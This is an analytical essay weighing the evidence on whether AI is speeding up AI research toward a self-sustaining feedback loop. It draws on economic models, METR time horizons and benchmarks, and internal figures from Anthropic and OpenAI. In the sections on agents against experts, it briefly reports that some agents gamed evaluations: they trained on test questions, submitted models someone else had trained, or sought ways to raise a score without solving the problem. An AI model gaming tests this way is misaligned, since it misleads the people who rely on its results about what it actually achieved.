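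On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump that full automation might bring. Chan and colleagues also assume that r stays constant and that compute and data cause no delays. They list reasons why their estimate of r might be too high, for example because training runs grew during the period the data cover, or too low, for example because it ignores post-training. The 17-month figure is best read as an illustration of what an r of 1.4 could mean.

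### Compute and staff at four companies

The Cobb-Douglas calculation assumes that σ between compute and labour is 1. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wanted to do, which let them estimate σ from how the mix changed with prices. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If companies respond by more than doubling their compute per employee, σ is above 1 and the two are substitutes. If compute per employee less than doubles, σ is below 1 and they are complements.

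Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers:

- When they measured compute directly, σ was 2.58. Halving its relative price would lead companies to use about six times as much per employee.
- When they measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

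Both answers come from the same 27 observations, in which companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over the decade. When people spend a larger share on something that is getting cheaper, they are usually using it in place of something else, so compute and labour look like substitutes. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of near-frontier size became more expensive relative to salaries. People probably can't do without something if they spend a larger share on it even as its price rises, so experiments and labour look like complements.

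The disagreement is therefore the same one Davidson and the sceptics have about whether small experiments are informative enough, and better statistics alone wouldn't resolve it. If small experiments aren't informative enough, the second answer is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion would then require progress to accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

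The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu found no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. The ratio is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. An error of the same factor every year would matter little, but if the ratio changed over time, both answers could be wrong.

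Many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu mention one piece of evidence against their first answer. If the direct measure of compute were right, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed σ, but it changed σ enormously. The data are too poor to give either value of σ much weight.

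### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli uses historical data differently, with separate returns for capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how much research it does per unit of compute on those tasks). If a model that already writes research code starts to write better code for the same money, Tadepalli counts this as efficiency, which is slightly unusual. Capability grows only when AI can do a task it couldn't do before.

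The tasks that only people can do set one limit on research, and the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies sets another. The two returns measure how quickly these limits rise. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles both limits.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. Converting horizons into a share of research also requires knowing how much of the work is in long tasks. Among METR's own test tasks, each time task length doubles, about 40% of the remaining work is in longer tasks. At that rate, if AI could do half of all research, one doubling of its time horizon would reduce the share left to people from 50% to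 20%, and a second would reduce it to 8%.

Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. With staff at leading companies growing about 2.4-fold a year and σ at 0.61, the return for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. At that return, each doubling of research effort raises the limit set by human tasks about elevenfold. However, the estimate of 3.45 is based on only 15 tasks, which took people between 4 and 18.5 hours. Including tasks that took as little as one hour lowers the return to about 1.4.

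The ideal data on efficiency would show how quickly better software lowers the cost of running a model of fixed ability. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate of this kind, based on the prices of openly available models on a test of graduate-level science. With cheaper hardware accounted for, costs fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. The other half goes to three studies of training, including one by Gundlach and colleagues with a figure of 9% a year. The resulting return is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

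This number depends heavily on the choice of data. It would be about 1.4 with the price data alone and 0.1 with Gundlach and colleagues' figure alone. It drops from 1.07 to 0.8 if research effort includes the growth in compute for experiments, as in Ho and Whitfill's company estimate.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. In 49% of them, capability and efficiency both improved fast enough to produce an explosion. Only capability did in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not the probability that an explosion will happen. The more reliable result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth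 with the fastest.

The model leaves out compute for experiments, and including it would presumably make explosions rarer. The model also treats an AI with far better judgement than any human researcher as merely a cheaper way to do the same task. Accounting for that better judgement could make explosions more likely.

### Measuring the strength of the feedback

To reach their conclusion that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, Cunningham and colleagues follow one trip round the loop and multiply three numbers:

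- how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%
- how much the capability of AI rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%
- how much research effort rises when the capability of AI rises by 1%

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and compute all seem to have roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. In past models, each doubling of training compute seems to have added about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

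They have almost no direct evidence about how much more capable AI speeds up research, so they ask how large the effect would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With a return of 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice the research effort. The 4.5 points gained from the last doubling must therefore be enough to double research effort, or about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

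The actual effect seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required them to become nearly twelve times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Research also needs compute, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast.

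The gap between 9% and 15% could close, because the threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as in the December 2025 study, the return to research rises to 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%. At Ho's best guess of tenfold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the fourfold gain that engineers reported would be more than enough to meet it. But if the true gain was only twofold, the effect is about 4% per point and the loop falls short of the threshold in all three cases. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

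The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been growing. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest point on the index may have a much larger effect than the average one. In a note for METR, two members of the group call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

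Companies could narrow the uncertainty considerably without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. No figures for spending on running AI systems are public. A randomised trial could measure how much more research people get done with a slightly better model. A cheap first step towards resolving the dispute over compute would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

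## Experiments on AI systems doing AI research

In November 2026 METR published a small pilot of such a trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model about four months newer. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

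Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining loop requires research productivity to rise about 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 1.8-fold gain would meet that threshold if the two models were no more than about four points apart. But a script's running time is easy to measure, and nobody had to decide whether the script was worth improving. AI probably helps less with research that lacks such a clear target.

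### Time horizons

METR is best known for its time horizons, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it makes them. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks, and uses the average time of their successful attempts as the length of each task. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The curve can be written as

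p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%. Task length measures how hard a task is for people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that horizons for 80% success were about one-fifth as long as those for 50%, which makes b about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would complete 80% of tasks that take people 2.4 hours, but would reach 99% only on tasks of three or four minutes. The 99% figure is an extrapolation, since METR has too few short tasks to measure it.

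Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic one, so there was no sign of growth that would reach infinity in a finite time. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. With the larger set, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

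These figures suggest that progress sped up, but they depend on the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of about an hour in early 2025. This may explain some of the apparent speed-up.

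By early 2026 the best models succeeded at most of the tasks. Only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR eventually labeled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The results had also become more sensitive to the method of analysis, and METR (2026) reduced some recent horizons by up to 20% after finding a mistake in its statistical model.

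The trend is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's more skilled workers attempted the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler did not test for.

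Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days). The update therefore shows very fast exponential growth, but no clear sign that the doubling time is still getting shorter.

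### Agents against experts

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, was an early direct comparison between AI agents and human researchers. It has seven machine-learning tasks, each with a starting solution, one to six high-end chips and a way to check the score. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total across several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried ideas quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did, which matters for research that takes weeks.

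*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger part of AI development. An agent has ten hours and one high-end chip to improve the score of a small language model, which has only been pretrained, on a given test. It may search the web, collect data and choose its own training method. In March 2026, models post-trained by the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the versions released by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. The developers had far more time and compute, and they were building models for general use. One agent beat the developers on a narrow target, raising a small Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's released version.

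Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a model that someone else had post-trained. A laboratory that relied on automated researchers would have to catch this cheating, and the checking could become a bottleneck.

Newer models do considerably better on this kind of work. One test is the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which METR (2026) describes as a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, largely because of Mythos 5.2's strong result on the speedrun. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

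Agents have also beaten people on a problem from AI safety research. In *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable answers. People may face the same problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

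Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, about 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had many more working hours than the humans and could submit methods for scoring as often as they liked, so the comparison is weak evidence about whose individual ideas were better. It does show that a company can make a lot of progress for little money on a problem that can be scored automatically.

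The gains carried over only partly. On new data, the agents' best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. When Anthropic tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents had also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Chan and colleagues count the experiment among the cases in which AI has outperformed human experts. The agents did score higher than the experts, but a laboratory can improve its models only with methods that also work outside the test.

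### Research without an automatic score

Much of research is choosing questions and interpreting results, and no program can score those decisions. METR's November update included tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

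*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies that each gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, so they couldn't look up the answer. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the paper's authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help but fell short on the research itself. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer answers that resemble their own. Still, the result agrees with METR's and with *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), which answers "No" based on early evidence from a test by Epoch AI.

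Chan and colleagues, however, mention an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. They also cite evidence that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. But peer review is noisy, and picking the better of two proposed ideas is easier than thinking of a good one.

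If this gap persists, AI will speed up the work of improving a known metric, but people will still have to choose the direction of research. By Amdahl's law, their share of the work would then limit the overall speed-up. The gap may instead close, since developers have only recently begun to measure how models compare with people on judgement tasks.

### From test scores to useful work

Even in programming, where results are easiest to check, AI's test scores have risen faster than its practical benefits. In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The AI tools mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

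The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. People can therefore be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their work.

METR began another round of the experiment in August 2025. In its February 2026 update, it reported that developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers now refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI. If the withheld tasks were the ones where AI helps most, the trial underestimated its benefit. METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up but considered the data too weak to show by how much, and began redesigning the experiment.

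The slowdown in the first trial doesn't necessarily conflict with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon. METR compares AI with people who are new to a task, and says that an hour's task in its tests is like an hour's work for a recent hire. The developers in the trial already knew their projects extremely well, and they had to meet standards that automatic tests don't cover.

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much those standards matter. SWE-bench is a widely used test in which an AI system tries to fix a problem in real software. A fix passes if the program's automatic tests then succeed. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and would have rejected about half of those that passed.

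The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the figure of about half is adjusted for this inconsistency. Human contributors would revise their work after a review, but the AI systems, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to do so. With feedback, more of their fixes might have been acceptable. The study therefore shows that the test overstates how much finished work these systems produced, but not that they were incapable of doing better.

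Benchmark scores can also improve faster than performance on useful work, because companies train models on tasks that a computer can check, and benchmarks contain the same kind of task. Real jobs depend on conversations and unwritten knowledge that a test designer has to leave out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index.

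Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify the gap. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave the best models of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam compares this with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, which imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratio is over 100, but it shouldn't be taken literally, because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours and people at a company may give AI tasks that are impossible or badly described. Even if the gap were much smaller, an AI system with a week-long time horizon would be far from able to replace a researcher for a week.

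### What small experiments miss

Automated researchers would also need compute to test their ideas. How much they need depends on whether small experiments can identify methods that will work in large training runs. The best evidence on this comes from Gundlach and colleagues' work on past algorithmic progress.

An earlier estimate had put the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues looked for its sources with ablation experiments, removing one innovation at a time from a modern model, retraining it and measuring how much efficiency was lost. In small models, the innovations they removed accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other studies that the remaining innovations contributed less than another factor of ten. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

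Repeating the comparison at several sizes showed that much of the rest came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. Most innovations helped about equally at every size, but the transformer's advantage grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, reaching 26-fold in the largest comparison.

If a company had a thousand times as many researchers after automation but the same number of chips, an equal split would shrink each researcher's experiments to a thousandth of their former size. An invention like the transformer that used to look 26 times as efficient would look only about 1.5 times as efficient, assuming the same trend holds for smaller models. At a ten-thousandth of the size, it would look worse than the method it was meant to replace, and the researchers might discard their most valuable discovery. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data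 Centre* (2026), a podcast with James Tillman and Tom Davidson, raises this concern about automated researchers. Its other example is mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each piece of text.

The researchers could reduce the problem by testing each idea at two or three small sizes and looking at the trend. The transformer's growing advantage was visible in such tests, which used a tiny fraction of the compute that companies use today. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate from very small runs and might learn to do it better. They could also screen ideas with little compute and pool their chips for the few that look promising. But a trend can change at larger sizes, and some abilities may not appear in small models at all, so researchers would still need the largest tests and could run only a few.

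### Experiments that would settle more

Ho and Whitfill proposed a trial with random compute budgets. It would directly test whether limited compute can stop a software intelligence explosion, but it would have to vary the ratio of researchers to chips widely. If compute and labour matter equally at the start, doubling the number of researchers with the same chips speeds up progress by 41% when ρ is 0 and by 38% when ρ is −0.4. No realistic trial could detect that difference. With a hundred times as many researchers, progress becomes ten times as fast when ρ is 0 and about four times as fast when ρ is −0.4.

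Experimenters can run a hundred times as many AI agents, whereas hiring a hundred times as many people for an experiment is impossible. They could set a fixed research task, then vary the number of agents and the number of chips the agents share. The results might differ for larger models, so they would have to repeat the trial with models of several sizes.

Trammell's proposal to put growing numbers of agents on one fixed problem needs a different setup, in which each agent keeps the same amount of compute as the group grows. Otherwise, a shortage of chips would look like a failure to work together. If ten agents then make progress only twice as fast as one, λ is about 0.3, well below the value in most models.

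In Anthropic's test of automated safety researchers, the experimenters gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still did better than the two people. This is an early hint that variety matters even in a group of nine, but the experiment didn't measure how much a tenth or a hundredth agent would add.

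METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 tests how a better model affects people's output, which is another part of the loop. Repeating it with every new model, and with tasks that require choosing what to work on, would show whether each step in capability adds more to research than the last. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data, and whether methods found in small training runs still work in the largest ones. Outsiders can study the role of data with modest resources, but testing methods in the largest runs takes as much compute as training a frontier model, and only a few companies have that much.

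## What has been measured inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their internal records of their own research, and Anthropic let METR study many more. These records are the most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, since a feedback loop would start inside such companies. But they are hard to check, because the companies decide what to measure and what to publish.

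### Code and research at Anthropic

Until early 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, it wrote more than 80%. In a securities filing in October, the company reported that the share for September was over 90%. The number of lines merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and, according to the October filing, over 45 times that level in the third.

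If the two counts are comparable, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. By METR's estimate, the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before, so lines of code are probably a poor guide to research progress. Anthropic had already warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

Some of Anthropic's other figures are better measures of the work's quality. The company runs the same test on each new model, asking Claude to speed up a script that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Like most tests on which AI does very well, this one has a goal that is fixed in advance.

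Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This suggests that newer models have better judgement than older ones. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

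In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on how those models distinguish leading a project from carrying out someone else's plan. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and full automation is plausibly close by the end of that year. Two figures are not enough to support this forecast. A straight line through them reaches about 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which many new technologies follow, would be above 90% by then.

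Staff estimates of their own productivity have also risen, from a median of fourfold in a March poll to about twelvefold in informal reports from the autumn. These estimates may be too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found it weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, Anthropic's framing may have affected the answers, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

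Epoch AI tried to measure output at OpenAI without counting lines of code. It had three language models estimate how many hours of human work went into each change to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and added up the hours for each contributor and day. The three models' rankings of the changes by size were very similar, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The method is therefore better for identifying unusually productive days than for measuring how much human work AI replaced. OpenAI's July figure, a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute that runs coding models, measures how much the company uses AI, which may have little to do with how much it benefits.

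### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

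The public evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster than before comes mostly from AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

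The result also depends on where the faster period starts. When Anthropic fitted its own scores around the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, progress was 1.9 times as fast if the faster period started at Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast if it started one model later, at Opus 4.6. With so few models, one very good release can change the estimate a lot.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this means it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's extra help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

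Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the details could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, measures of the intermediate steps in training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of it could be interpreted in more than one way. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

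The doubling therefore deserves more trust than the 80%. Outsiders can at least argue about the doubling because the index scores are public, whereas they have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%. METR took no payment from Anthropic and seems to have tried hard to say what it could not show, but it saw several plausible interpretations of the same evidence and could have chosen the wrong one.

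### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it in two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

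In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

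In a filing at the start of November, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The statement was therefore a forecast by people with access to unreleased models, not a new measurement. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had met the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance, so the exact date of crossing matters much less than whether the pace is still rising.

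### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The company measured how well each model, before any post-training, predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reports the result as log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

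*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If compute grows at a steady rate, a scaling law would instead predict a smaller drop each year.

The faster fall could have a cause other than AI doing research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. The break in the trend coincides with a model nicknamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together at once. In this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of human research, then used chips it previously couldn't use well.

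This would make the factor of seven misleading, because it compares an unusually slow period with an unusually fast one. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but it is a simpler explanation than an intelligence explosion and fits the timing. If a backlog caused the speedup, the loss should soon go back to falling more slowly as the backlog runs out, whereas it could keep falling quickly if AI were finding the improvements.

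OpenAI's expectations fit the modest interpretation. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. That suggests most of the improvement in 2026 came from sources other than such breakthroughs.

Loss also leaves out a large part of progress. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, as Lorica notes, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. This is largely because o3 had much more reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in December, also notes that loss measures only the first stage of training.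 The sevenfold figure for OpenAI and the doubling at Anthropic therefore measure different things, and one could rise sharply while the other stayed the same.

### From 45 times the code to twice the progress

Anthropic's engineers produce over 45 times as much code as in 2024, but its models are improving only about twice as fast. Amdahl's law offers a simple explanation. Suppose coding used to be half of the work, AI makes it 45 times faster, and the other half takes as long as ever. The speed-up is then

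1/(0.5 + 0.5/45) = 1.96

This is very close to METR's 1.9, but the match means little because I made the numbers agree by assuming that coding was half of the work. With the other half unchanged, the formula gives 1.8 if coding becomes ten times faster and just under 2 if it becomes a thousand times faster, so almost any large coding speedup would have fitted.

Nobody has published a measurement of that share. Producing 45 times as many lines also doesn't mean writing the same code 45 times faster, because AI tends to write longer code and people now ask for things they would never have bothered to write themselves. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

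A different calculation gives nearly the same result. Suppose coding and other work matter equally, but more of one can partly make up for less of the other, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula. Then 45 times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by √45 = 6.7. If researchers and compute also matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, software improves √6.7 = 2.6 times as fast. Software accounts for roughly half of AI progress, so overall progress is about 1.8 times as fast.

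Both calculations fit the data, but their predictions differ. Under Amdahl's law, even unlimited code could not more than double the old pace until AI sped up the other half of the work. In the Cobb-Douglas version, a further tenfold increase in code would raise the pace to about 2.8 times the old one.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied Cobb-Douglas and closely related models to the earlier eightfold figure. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code was as useful and concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the condition is hard to meet.

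Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much more productive researchers must be for the overall pace of progress to double. Software is only one source of progress, so it has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If compute for experiments matters as much as researchers do, researchers must be 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final guess is about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff report.

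That agreement is encouraging but not very strong. The tenfold figure depends on the assumption about compute, and staff have overestimated their gains before. If other factors caused more of the acceleration than METR thinks, researchers may have sped up much less.

### How strong the loop is

In September, Naam argued in *Where's the intelligence explosion?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Later figures from METR and Cotra allow a rough check of that estimate.

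Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency used to triple every year. If it has recently grown 2.5 to 3 times as fast, it rose about 20-fold in a year, or 4.3 doublings. With a return to research of 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency, AI would have had to double research effort 4.3 times that year to sustain the feedback loop on its own. If AI made researchers ten times as productive, and compute matters as much as labor, effort rose only 3.2-fold, or 1.7 doublings. The loop would need to be about 2.6 times stronger to sustain itself.

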